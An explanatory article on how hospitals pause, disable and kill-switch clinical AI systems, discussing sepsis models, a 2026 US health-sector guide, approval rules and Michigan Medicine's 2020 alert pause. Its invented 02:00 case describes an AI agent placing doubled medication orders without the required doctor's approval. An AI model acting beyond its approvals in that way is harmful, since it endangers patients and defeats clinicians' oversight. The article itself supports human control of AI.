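# Emergency pause and disablement of clinical AI systems: who may stop them, what happens to patients, and what must be recorded

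## What it means to pause a clinical AI system

Clinical AI systems are programs that take part in patient care by estimating risks, sorting scans, drafting notes, carrying out tasks or dosing drugs. The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health record in 2024. A pause is a temporary, reversible halt of some or all of a system's functions. Hospitals may need one at short notice, because a model that worked last month can fail when the mix of patients shifts or a software update alters the data it receives. Michigan Medicine, for example, paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020. A May 2026 guide from the US Health Sector Coordinating Council sets out requirements for a pause control.

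### Kinds of clinical AI

An alerting model estimates a patient's risk of some event and warns staff when the estimate passes a threshold. It is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient. Many alerting models look for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the current sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and by August 2025 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it.

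Imaging triage software moves scans that it flags as positive ahead of the others waiting for a radiologist, as *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* explains. The radiologist still reads every scan, but nobody approves the new order before it takes effect. Radiology accounted for 76.5% of the 1,357 US listings of regulated AI devices in January 2026, according to *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026), though the list counts some updated versions of a product separately.

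Note-writing tools, or ambient scribes, record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft a note, which the clinician edits and signs. More than 4,800 clinicians at the Cleveland Clinic have used one across more than 3.5 million encounters, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the clinic and the vendor.

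An AI agent carries out steps itself, such as placing orders or sending messages. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if, for example, it works in several steps where each result shapes the next, or uses outside tools and databases while it works. They found that most of the research was still confined to benchmarks and controlled tests. Closed-loop devices go furthest in acting on their own. They measure something in the patient's body and adjust a treatment in response, as an automated insulin pump adjusts insulin in response to blood sugar.

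How much a halt disrupts care depends largely on the role staff have in the process. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems whose output staff review before using it, and "human-on-the-loop" for systems that act first and staff check afterwards. An automated system does the task and passes on only the cases that meet set criteria. A clinician who loses an alert or a draft note still makes the decision, but stopping an agent or a closed-loop device can leave nobody doing the task.

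### One sepsis alert from start to finish

COMPOSER, a sepsis model, went live in two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model works in enough detail to follow a single alert.

A platform on Amazon's cloud continuously receives admission, discharge and transfer messages and uses them to track who is in the department. Once an hour it logs in to the health record with digital credentials and fetches each patient's data, including vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and medicines. A neural network uses these data to calculate a risk score for sepsis starting within the next four hours. The platform writes the score and the main reasons for it into a table in the patient's record. If the score is above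 the threshold, a warning appears when a nurse opens the chart. The nurse can reply that there is no sign of infection, that a sepsis work-up is already under way, or that he or she will notify the doctor immediately. If the nurse chooses the last reply, the warning offers a secure chat with the doctor.

Someone could stop COMPOSER by cutting this chain at any of five points. Boussina and colleagues tested none of these cuts, so the consequences below are inferred from the design they describe.

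| Where the cut falls | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | New scores and alerts, and any quality checks that rely on the feed | Bedside measurements, laboratory tests and the record itself, including the last score |
| Scoring | New scores and alerts | Data collection, so that analysts can score the same patients later |
| Display | The warning to the nurse | Hourly scores, which analysts can compare with what happened to the patients |
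| Action | The chat with the doctor from inside the warning | The warning; the nurse can still telephone |
| Credentials | Every function that depends on that login | Anything that runs over another connection |

A data feed that fails partially is probably more dangerous than one that fails completely. If only the admission messages stop, the platform may keep scoring the patients already on its list while new arrivals get no score. If laboratory results stop but vital signs continue, the model may work from old or missing values. COMPOSER partly guards against this by marking a case "indeterminate" when the data look too unlike its training examples, but that check was built for unusual patients and typing errors, and it may not catch every broken feed.

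Revoking credentials is attractive because a hospital can do it without help from the company that runs the model, but it may not cut off the system completely or immediately. COMPOSER reads the record through one interface and writes its scores back with a different type of message, so revoking the login for reading would not by itself remove its ability to write to the record. A login token already issued by the hospital may also keep working until it expires.

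If a pause cuts off the data, the scoring or the display, the nurse sees the same screen as for a low-risk patient. COMPOSER generated 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, so a nurse could work for weeks before suspecting that something was wrong. Whoever orders a pause therefore also has to tell the staff.

### Degrees of stopping

Disablement means taking an AI system out of clinical use until a formal decision allows its return. The main difference from a pause is that the person in charge can lift a pause once the immediate worry has passed, but a disabled system needs a review first. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends such a review before software that reads tissue slides is reactivated, with new validation where warranted if a scanner, a staining method or the model has changed.

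Either measure can cover a whole hospital, one model or one ward, and the choice of scope can matter a good deal to patients. After COMPOSER's launch, deaths from sepsis fell significantly at one of the two San Diego hospitals, an urban "safety net" hospital, but did not change significantly at the other. If those results are right, stopping COMPOSER would harm patients more at the safety net hospital.

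Rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. This works only if someone has kept the earlier version in working order, and *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* lists a registry of models and stored versions among the basic requirements. The earlier version may also be worse. When four US health systems moved to Epic's second sepsis model, they left the first one calculating scores in the background, which would have made a return fairly easy. But Wong and colleagues found that, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 7% and 14% of the patients the old model flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one. Going back would therefore make sense only if the new model had failed badly.

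In silent running, the model keeps working and the system logs its outputs, but clinicians do not see them. Hospitals mostly use it before launch. The COMPOSER team had physicians review hidden alerts and adjusted the model in response. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes the same arrangement for X-ray software in the British health service and calls it "shadow mode". Silent running is just as useful after a halt, because analysts can watch a suspect model on live data without exposing patients to it. Old test results are a poor substitute, since *DEPLOYR* (2023), an account of twelve models that ran silently at Stanford Health Care, found that performance on live patients differed from the estimates made on past records.

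Running a model silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, has the same effect on a patient's care as switching it off. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both Epic models silently for a fair comparison, but could not because the hospitals depended on the models for care.

Permanent retirement is the last degree of stopping a system, and it is more a project than an emergency measure. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, includes data transfer, a record of lessons learned and notice to the people affected as parts of retirement.

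### The safe state

A safe state is the condition a halted system enters, chosen so that the halt itself does not endanger patients. A fail-safe default is preset behaviour that brings the system to that state without further human action. Both depend on a manual fallback, the documented way staff do the task while the AI is off.

When AI triage of imaging is paused, radiologists simply read scans in order of arrival, but this can delay reports on critical cases. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival and later with AI. For the 28 most critical X-rays, the average time from the start of a reading session to the finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42. Part of the reduction came from a tool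 that drafted the reports, and the study timed reading sessions, not real patients' waits, so the figures give only a rough estimate of the delay a department would face if it switched triage off.

Clinicians can write their own notes when an AI scribe stops, although a halt in the middle of a consultation may lose what the patient has already said. Agents are harder to stop safely, because an agent may have placed an order but not yet sent the accompanying message. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose a control layer that would stop unapproved steps, send timeouts and conflicts to preset fallbacks, and treat an agent's freedom to act as a permission that the hospital can revoke. An agent without that permission could presumably still suggest the next step to a clinician. The design is not yet in use. For a closed-loop infusion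 device, the safe state may be a fixed rate rather than off, because a patient who depends on the infusion still needs the drug.

### Missed stops and wrongful stops

A pause control can go wrong by failing to halt a harmful system (a missed stop) or by halting a useful one without good cause (a wrongful stop).

The COMPOSER study gives some idea of how many deaths a wrongful stop might cause. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% of sepsis patients would have died in hospital without the alerts, compared with the 9.5% who did. That is 22 more survivors in about five months, or roughly one a week across the two departments. The estimate compares periods before and after the launch, with no randomised control group, and the uncertainty is wide, with a reduction of anywhere from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. If part of the benefit came from staff who had become more alert to sepsis,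 not all of it would disappear on the day of a halt.

The harm from failing to pause a faulty system is harder to estimate. Even when Epic's newer model works as intended, staff must assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours, and a faulty model would waste more of their time. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The COMPOSER study did not measure the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so its figures leave out any harm from false alarms.

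A control that makes needless halts rarer can easily make missed stops more common, and vice versa. For example, multi-party authorisation requires two or more authorised people to approve an action before it takes effect. In an invented case, one person acting alone would order a needless halt in 10% of false alarms and fail to act in 10% of real emergencies. If two such people must agree, and they judge independently, needless halts fall to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) but missed stops rise to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If either may act alone, needless halts rise to 19% and missed stops fall to 1%. Colleagues who look at the same screen do not judge independently, so the real figures would differ, but the errors would change in the same directions. Hospitals can limit the increase in missed stops with a quorum, written "m of n", because any two of five on-call managers are easier to reach than two particular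 ones.

Automatic triggers have the same problem. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning and stop thresholds for a model's measured performance, but a stricter threshold will halt more systems that are working properly as well as catch more failures. Poursoltan and colleagues also point out that if an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted harm, the prediction looks wrong in the data. A threshold on measured accuracy could therefore switch off a model because its alerts were preventing harm. This is a good reason to have a person review the figures before a halt, at least when the danger is not immediate. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arrangement at Stanford Health Care, where each monitoring plan names the measures, the review times, the person responsible and the action to take.

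### Permission, identity and the record

Role-based access gives permission to a job role rather than a named person, so whoever is the senior nurse on duty can order the pause. This suits hospitals, where staff change every shift, but it does not settle who is responsible for the system in the long run. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, asks for a named clinical owner as well, arguing that oversight works only if someone has both the information and the authority to act.

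Strong authentication, also called multi-factor authentication, requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a hardware key. Requiring it for shutdown makes it harder for an intruder or a prankster to disable a useful system, but it also prevents a nurse who has left the key in a locker from stopping a system that is causing harm.

An audit log records who did what and when. An immutable log cannot be altered or deleted by the people and programs it records; a tamper-evident log may be alterable, but any change leaves a trace. Xu, Bao and colleagues propose a control layer that would log the user's identity, the time, the model version, the output and the clinician's response, adding new entries without ever overwriting old ones. It would also keep a hash of the input data, a short code calculated from the data that almost certainly changes if anyone edits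 them. Without such entries, staff reviewing a night with no sepsis alerts cannot tell whether someone ordered a pause, the data feed broke, or no patient crossed the threshold.

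## The 2026 US health-sector guide and its requirements for a pause control

The requirements for a pause control come from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). The council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector. Its cybersecurity working group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, drug and device makers, insurers and health IT companies. The guide names ten primary authors, including two from hospitals or hospital groups and six from technology or device companies such as Google and Philips.

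The guide is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee compliance with any law. It uses "must" for baseline requirements, "should" for strongly recommended practices and "may" for optional ones. A hospital that adopts the guide should turn every "must" into an internal rule that it can enforce.

The guide covers cybersecurity, and clinical safety only where the two overlap. This may be why its pause rule guards more carefully against wrongful stops than against failures to stop a system when needed.

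### The pause rule

Under the guide, a hospital needs a controlled way to disable or pause an AI system, with documented risk assessments and emergency procedures to govern its use. This control must require "role-based, multi-party authorization for high-impact actions", enforce multi-factor authentication, generate immutable audit logs and default to fail-safe behaviour that keeps patients safe.

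Both sentences are in a paragraph about credentials, which are the keys, tokens and certificates that an AI system uses to log in to other software. The paragraph also requires hospitals to replace credentials on a schedule, let them expire and revoke those of retired systems. The pause therefore seems meant to work by suspending the system's login. That would also explain the requirement for several approvers, since an intruder who took over one administrator's account could otherwise switch off every sepsis alert in a hospital.

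This placement has drawbacks. A model built into the health record may have no login of its own to suspend, and according to the guide's advice on inventories, a hospital may not see such embedded AI as a separate component. Staff who write clinical downtime plans also have little reason to read a paragraph on credentials. They are more likely to read the chapters on incident response and AI agents, neither of which mentions a need for several approvers.

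The guide does not specify how many approvers are needed, what their roles are or what happens if the second person does not answer the phone, so hospitals would have to decide these things themselves. Two technicians from the same team might satisfy the rule, or "role-based" might mean that the approvers need different jobs. The rule makes no exception to multi-factor authentication for emergencies.

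The guide also does not list what the log of a pause must contain. It has such a list for AI agents, which includes the action, the data the agent read or changed, the trigger and the person who authorised the agent to operate. For a pause, a hospital would have to decide for itself whether to record who ordered the stop, why, when it took effect and who told the wards.

The fail-safe clause most likely means that a halted AI system should enter a safe state. But the sentence is about the pause control, so it could also mean that the control itself should fail safely, for example by halting the AI if the approvers do not respond. Halting by default would be sensible for an agent that places orders but might be dangerous for a device that a patient depends on. The guide does not describe a safe state for any type of system, though for regulated devices it refers hospitals to the manufacturer's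 labelling for the fallback modes and what the user must do when automation stops.

### Immediate containment

The incident response chapter describes a much faster procedure. To contain the damage, staff first use the kill switch or the manual fallback to take the AI system out of clinical work. They should save the model's weights, settings and logs before anyone tries to repair it, and revoke or replace its credentials if they suspect an intruder. After that they isolate the affected data feeds, contact the vendor, activate the clinical fallback procedures and notify clinical leaders.

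That order could cause trouble on the wards, because the system stops in the immediate stage but staff notify clinical leaders only in the next, "short-term" stage. Nurses could meanwhile keep relying on alerts that have stopped, so it would be safer to tell the wards at the moment of the halt. The chapter also requires staff to ensure that containment does not affect clinical workflow. This is hard to take literally, because removing a tool from the workflow affects it.

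The guide requires hospitals to have more than an off switch for AI agents. If an agent is replacing one blood thinner with another and is switched off after cancelling the old order but before placing the new one, the patient is left with neither drug. Hospitals must therefore be able to interrupt an agent partway through a sequence, stop unfinished actions where technically feasible, hold pending actions for a person to review, and preserve the agent's state for investigators. They must assign this procedure to specific roles and test it at least once a year.

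The Health Sector Coordinating Council's companion on bought-in AI, the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), came out a month before the guide and sets out a graduated response. Staff first limit how many requests the system can handle, then restrict its inputs and outputs, then remove some of its capabilities and finally shut it down, with a plan for continuing care at each level. For an agent, removing capabilities could mean taking away its permission to place orders while leaving it able to read charts. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes autonomy as "a dial, not a switch", and the graduated response applies much the same idea to stopping. This approach suits slow problems, such as a model whose accuracy is drifting. When an agent is placing wrong medication orders, staff should start by removing its ability to order, because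 working up from the mildest measure would waste time.

The guide specifies how often hospitals must test a stop, but neither its main text nor its technical appendix on agents sets a maximum time from the decision to the halt. At least once a year, staff must test agent containment and the manual fallback, and hold a tabletop exercise in which they talk through an invented incident. The exercises should cover each of the six categories of incident at least once every two years. The main text requires yearly containment tests for all agents, while the appendix lists containment drills only for those in the highest risk tier. In the recommended inventory of AI systems, hospitals should record how long it takes a person to intervene in an agent's work and whether the intervention can halt actions already under way. A hospital could measure this time during its yearly containment test.

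### Returning a system to service

After an incident, the hospital must do three things before it switches the system back on. It must find and fix the root cause. It must retest the model against the original benchmarks and on data representative of the incident period. It must also have clinicians check whether any patient treated during that period needs follow-up. The hospital should then reconsider the system's risk tier and record the lessons.

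The test on data from the incident period is the most useful of these. If a change in the laboratory feed caused the failure, the model could pass its original benchmarks and still fail again as soon as it returned to use.

These conditions make sense for disablement but are burdensome for a short pause. If a doctor pauses a tool for twenty minutes over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, there is no root cause to fix. The guide has no simpler process for such a case, and staff who expect weeks of paperwork may hesitate to stop a tool. A hospital could reasonably let the person in charge lift a precautionary pause with a note of the reason, and reserve the full conditions for confirmed faults.

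### Who decides

The guide's responsibility matrix lists who does each task, who is accountable for the result, who is consulted and who is kept informed. Four of its rows on incidents are relevant to a pause.

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Gives input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying the incident; activating the kill switch or fallback | Security and IT operations | Chief information security officer for security; chief medical officer for clinical safety | Business owner, privacy officer, patient safety officer |
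| Containing an agent; revoking credentials; preserving evidence; dealing with the vendor | Security, IT operations and identity management teams | Chief information security officer and general counsel | AI programme lead, business owner, procurement, vendor |
| Assessing the effect on patients | Clinical review team, quality staff, patient safety officer | Chief medical officer | Clinical informatics, business owner, data scientists |
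| Testing the model again; corrective action; notifying regulators | Data scientists, compliance and regulatory staff | AI programme lead and general counsel | Security, clinical leaders, quality staff, privacy officer |

Nurses, ward doctors and pharmacists are the people most likely to notice a fault, but the matrix does not give them access to the kill switch. For AI agents, it lists no clinical roles, even as a source of advice, although the "business owner" of a clinical tool may be a clinician. This gap is surprising because only a clinician can judge whether it is safe to leave a change of treatment half-finished.

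The incident playbook template puts the chief information security officer or security director in command, with the chief medical officer or patient safety officer leading on clinical safety. It leaves each hospital to write its own containment steps. It also sorts incidents by cause, which may be unclear at first. An agent that submits an order without the required approval has taken an "unauthorized action", while an agent that had permission but chose the wrong dose looks more like a "model failure". A nurse who sees a wrong order on the screen cannot tell which has happened, so the reporting route should be the same for both.

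The appendix on agents requires human involvement in clinical actions for high-risk agents and approval of each consequential action for critical ones. It does not specify who may halt an agent that acts outside these controls.

Small hospitals, which the guide defines as having fewer than 200 beds, may give AI oversight to an existing committee and appoint a part-time liaison. They may also combine roles in the matrix, provided someone still answers for each task and the required consultation still takes place. Their minimum controls include an incident playbook with a kill switch. They should also ask each vendor to confirm that the hospital can disable or bypass the product safely. The guide's priority contract clauses for small hospitals do not include a right to do this, so it would be prudent to put the vendor's answer into the contract.

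Combining roles also makes it harder to follow a rule that requires several approvers. If the same person heads both IT and security, a hospital has one fewer manager to call at night.

### Does a stop need two approvers?

The guide calls for immediate containment, but its pause rule requires at least two people for "high-impact actions". These provisions conflict if stopping a system counts as a high-impact action, and the guide does not define that term.

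The companion guide sorts AI systems into four levels according to the harm they could do if they fail. Automated dosing recommendations and AI-driven triage are "high impact", while ventilators, insulin pumps and fully automated clinical pathways are "critical". A hospital might borrow this scale to decide which pauses need two approvers, but it would then need two approvers to stop the systems that can do the most damage while staff look for the second. The scale also doesn't measure the harm from pausing an agent, which may be small even when the harm from leaving it running is large.

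Hospitals would do better to judge a stop by its own consequences. Pausing a note-writing tool on one ward for an hour does little damage, whereas halting every closed-loop infusion device in intensive care could injure patients. Hospitals should work this out before an emergency, and the guide offers a way to do it. They should assess what would happen if each AI system were unavailable for one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or a week. They could use the results to decide which systems one person may stop alone.

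The literal wording favours the stricter interpretation. The guide uses "must" for multi-party authorisation, but the instruction to use the kill switch immediately appears in a list of containment actions with neither "must" nor "should". Hospitals must also have the technical ability to halt an agent's sequence, but this requirement does not specify how many people have to agree to use it. A compliance officer who turned every "must" into an internal rule, as the guide recommends, would require several approvers and could easily leave out the word "immediate".

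Other passages suggest that one person could act alone. The matrix assigns the kill switch to security and IT operations. Senior officers answer for the result, which is different from approving the action in advance. The pause rule also refers to emergency procedures, which a hospital could use to write an exception. The guide puts patient safety first when clinical and security advice conflict, although that passage covers decisions by a governance committee, which would normally have days or weeks for discussion.

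The guide does not settle how many people must approve a pause, so each hospital has to decide this in its own procedures. A reasonable solution is to let one authorised person on duty pause most systems alone, but require two people to lift the pause on a high-risk system, to disable it permanently, or to halt a device whose sudden loss could hurt someone. Letting one person act alone makes sense because staff can reverse a mistaken pause within minutes, whereas a delay could let a patient receive a harmful dose that cannot be taken back. An attacker with one stolen account could still pause useful tools. Automatically notifying a second manager of every pause would reduce that risk without delaying the pause.

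### Wrong medication orders at 02:00

An invented case shows how much the choice could matter. A 40-bed hospital uses an AI agent that reviews patients' medicines overnight and prepares orders for a doctor to approve. At midnight the vendor installs an update that resets the approval setting, a type of fault the companion guide mentions. From 02:00 the agent submits an order every two minutes without approval, each for twice the intended dose. One doctor is on duty in the emergency department, no pharmacist is in the building, and the IT technician is on call at home.

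| Time | Event | Wrong orders so far |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent submits its first order. | 1 |
| 02:12 | A nurse notices that a patient's dose has doubled and calls the doctor. | 7 |
| 02:15 | The doctor cancels that order and finds others like it. The agent carries on. | 8 |
| 02:19 | The doctor telephones the technician. | 10 |
| 02:27 | The technician has logged in with a password and a hardware key and is ready to halt the agent. | 14 |

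By this point an important safeguard has already failed. The companion guide recommends that AI only suggest medication changes and never carry them out, and the main guide lists clinical orders among the actions that should require human approval. Letting the agent's own settings enforce that approval was also a mistake. If the health record had blocked any order without a doctor's name attached, the update would have caused many rejected orders but no danger to patients.

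At 02:15 the doctor can cancel any individual order but has no authority over the agent. The guide requires that clinicians be able to override a decision support tool's recommendations, but overriding one does not stop the next, so the doctor could spend the rest of the night cancelling orders as fast as the agent produces them.

The outcome at 02:27 depends on how the hospital interprets the pause rule. If the technician may act alone, the agent stops with 14 wrong orders in the record. If the hospital requires a second approver, the technician calls the head of IT, who does not answer, and then the chief medical officer, who wakes up, finds the hardware key and approves the halt at 02:47. By then there are 24 wrong orders. If the nurse had been able to pause the agent from the ward, it could have stopped at 02:13 with seven. These figures follow from the timings chosen for the example,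 but they suggest that a hospital could gain about as much by letting nurses pause the agent from the ward as by dropping the second approver.

All the orders remain active after the halt until someone cancels them, and a nurse on another ward may be preparing one of the doses. The first calls should therefore be to the wards, to tell staff not to give any medicine ordered since 02:00 until the doctor has checked it. If the agent left a change half finished, the doctor has to decide whether to restore the old order. The guide requires staff to establish which patients and decisions the fault affected and over what period, and they need the agent's log to find every affected patient.

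Meanwhile, the technician should copy the logs and settings before the vendor repairs anything. The guide recommends revoking the agent's credentials if staff suspect an intruder. At 02:27 nobody knows whether the cause is a bug or an attack, so revoking them anyway would be wise.

Other hospitals may have installed the same update. The guide's proposed contract terms would require a vendor to report a failure of a model's integrity within 72 hours. That is far too slow for a fault that produces 30 wrong orders an hour, and a hospital that discovers such a fault would help other hospitals by calling them directly.

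Small hospitals also have difficulty meeting the conditions for returning an agent to service. This one has no data scientists to retest the agent, so it would depend on evidence from the vendor whose update caused the failure. Until the agent is back in service, the doctors enter orders themselves, which the manual fallback should have prepared them to do.

### What hospitals say they do

*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health IT leaders treat the kill switch as part of a tool's design and plan it before launch. This is the right time, because a hospital has more influence over a vendor before it signs the contract than after the first incident.

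UCHealth in Colorado gives the most specific public account. Its chief medical and innovation officer, Richard Zane, described its agents in an article from the trade publication Becker's, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026). The agents work on administrative documents, patient flow, billing and scheduling. They have an immediate kill switch, full audit logs, live performance dashboards and strict permissions, and they have no access to ordering. New agents can start in something like silent running and gain autonomy only after proving accurate.

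The 02:00 case should therefore be impossible at UCHealth as long as those permissions hold. The hospital's AI can still prepare orders for a clinician to accept with a click, so a tired doctor could approve a wrong dose out of habit, and a kill switch would not prevent that. Like the guide, the article does not say who may use the switch, whether one person is enough, or how long it takes to work.

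Other organisations in the article reduce the problem by restricting what agents may do. Yale New Haven Health requires human involvement in all clinical decision and diagnostic support, but lets administrative agents act alone, with periodic audits, once they exceed set benchmarks. Its chief digital health officer, Lee Schwamm, was concerned that agents might violate role-based access controls. If they do, removing an agent's permission to place orders may not be enough, and staff will need a way to stop it completely. Hoag Health System in California had not deployed agents. Kathy Azeez-Narain, its chief digital and customer innovation officer, doubted that the oversight needed for full deployment was widely in place yet.

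These are executives' statements about their own organisations, and none describes an actual emergency stop. They are better evidence of what hospitals consider good practice than of how well the switches work.

Umberto Tachinardi, an executive at UC Health in Cincinnati (a separate organisation from the one in Colorado), said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production* that a health system can exit a pilot but not a tool in regular use, because of the cost and the liability for data. He was talking about giving up a product permanently, and a pause of a few hours need not break a contract. But even a short pause will be expensive for a hospital that has built its work around a tool, and managers may be slower to order one.

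The number of tools makes this harder. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds at least 12 a month, and Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses. Inova used to track its features in spreadsheets and Word documents. A technician on call cannot remember how to stop 100 different systems, so the inventory needs to show where each system's switch is, who may use it and what staff do while the system is paused.

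Accreditation may eventually push hospitals to settle these details. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. *When the software stops asking*, from the newsletter AI Health Pulse, lists that guidance among its sources and advises hospitals to build the audit trail before they give agents more autonomy. The Health Sector Coordinating Council does not cite the joint guidance in its guide, but it advises hospitals to expect AI-specific accreditation requirements from the Joint Commission and to design oversight that can accommodate them.

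## Michigan Medicine's pause of sepsis alerts in April 2020

Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, each hospital decides what justifies a pause. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, faced that decision in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, six years before the guide came out. Its nurses were getting more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and no study had yet shown whether the alerts were wrong. Researchers there have since studied the model on data from before, during and after the pause, which makes it possible to assess the decision.

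### From score to alert

The alerts came from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018. The model uses data already in the health record to give each adult inpatient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, described the score in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model updates the score every 15 minutes, while *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports every 20 minutes.

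The model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item of patient data (x) by a fixed weight (b), adds up the results and converts the sum into a percentage:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

"Penalised" means that the developers' method kept the weights small to avoid fitting the model to quirks of the training data. Epic set the weights using pooled records from three healthcare organisations, not including Michigan Medicine. The weights stay the same wherever the model runs. As an invented example, if a fever doubled the odds of sepsis in the formula, a patient with a score of 4 who developed a fever would move to about 8, whether the cause was a bacterial infection or a coronavirus.

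An alert fires when a patient's score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine's operations committee chose 6. Aquino, writing in the trade magazine CAP Today, describes another hospital that set the threshold at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. The alert there is a pop-up warning that the patient is at risk of sepsis. These thresholds are low. By the model's own estimate, a patient who scores exactly 6 has a 6% chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, so a hospital that alerts at 6 accepts many false alarms.

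### The pause

Michigan Medicine had an inpatient with confirmed COVID-19 by 11 March 2020, according to Masson's hospital statement, *Michigan Medicine COVID-19 update, March 11*. The hospital is near Detroit, one of the first US hotspots, and accepted more transfers of patients who needed critical care, according to *T-Minus 10 Days*, an account of its emergency planning.

Nurses then reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. If the patient in the March statement was that first admission, the pause fell between 1 and 8 April.

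The hospital's clinical AI governing committee decided to pause the alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues. The committee's chair, presumably Singh, co-wrote the letter. A committee decision would probably meet the guide's later requirement for several approvers, and it was practical here because the danger was building up over days. The published accounts do not give the date of the first complaint, so they don't show how long nurses waited for an answer.

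The letter uses the words "deactivated" and "decommission", but the committee seems to have stopped only the display of alerts. The model went on calculating scores. Kamran and colleagues later analysed scores for all adult hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, a period that includes the pause. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* explains that the model had already produced these scores in the hospital's normal operations, so the researchers did not have to reconstruct any.

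Michigan Medicine later resumed the alerts. It was one of four health systems in the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, all of which used the first version of the model for live alerts until they replaced it with the second. Michigan's data on the second version begin on 11 November 2024, so the old alerts must have resumed at some point in the four and a half years before that. None of these accounts gives the date of the restart, who approved it or any test the model had to pass first. Michigan Medicine had kept the scores, so it could have run the retest on incident data that the 2026 guide now requires.

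### More alerts from fewer patients

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the surge to dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because the data it is used on no longer match the data it was trained on. They say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so that alerts became "spurious".

Dataset shift is usually less dramatic than this. The letter sorts its causes into changes in technology, in patients or settings, and in behaviour. For instance, a routine update to the health record can change how a variable is defined. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement to the letter describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly performed worse when the hospital changed its data management software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Shift can also build up over years. *Evaluation of domain generalization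 and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked whether Michigan's nurses were right about the number of alerts, using scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 at four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The study aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, with a maximum of one per patient per day. Because it applied the same rule everywhere, its counts may differ from the number of pop-ups staff saw.

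| Week beginning, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alerts rose by 43% between the week beginning three weeks before the first case and the week beginning three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase, while smaller ones varied more. The pause at Michigan coincided with the rise, so the nurses had noticed a real change that was also happening at other hospitals.

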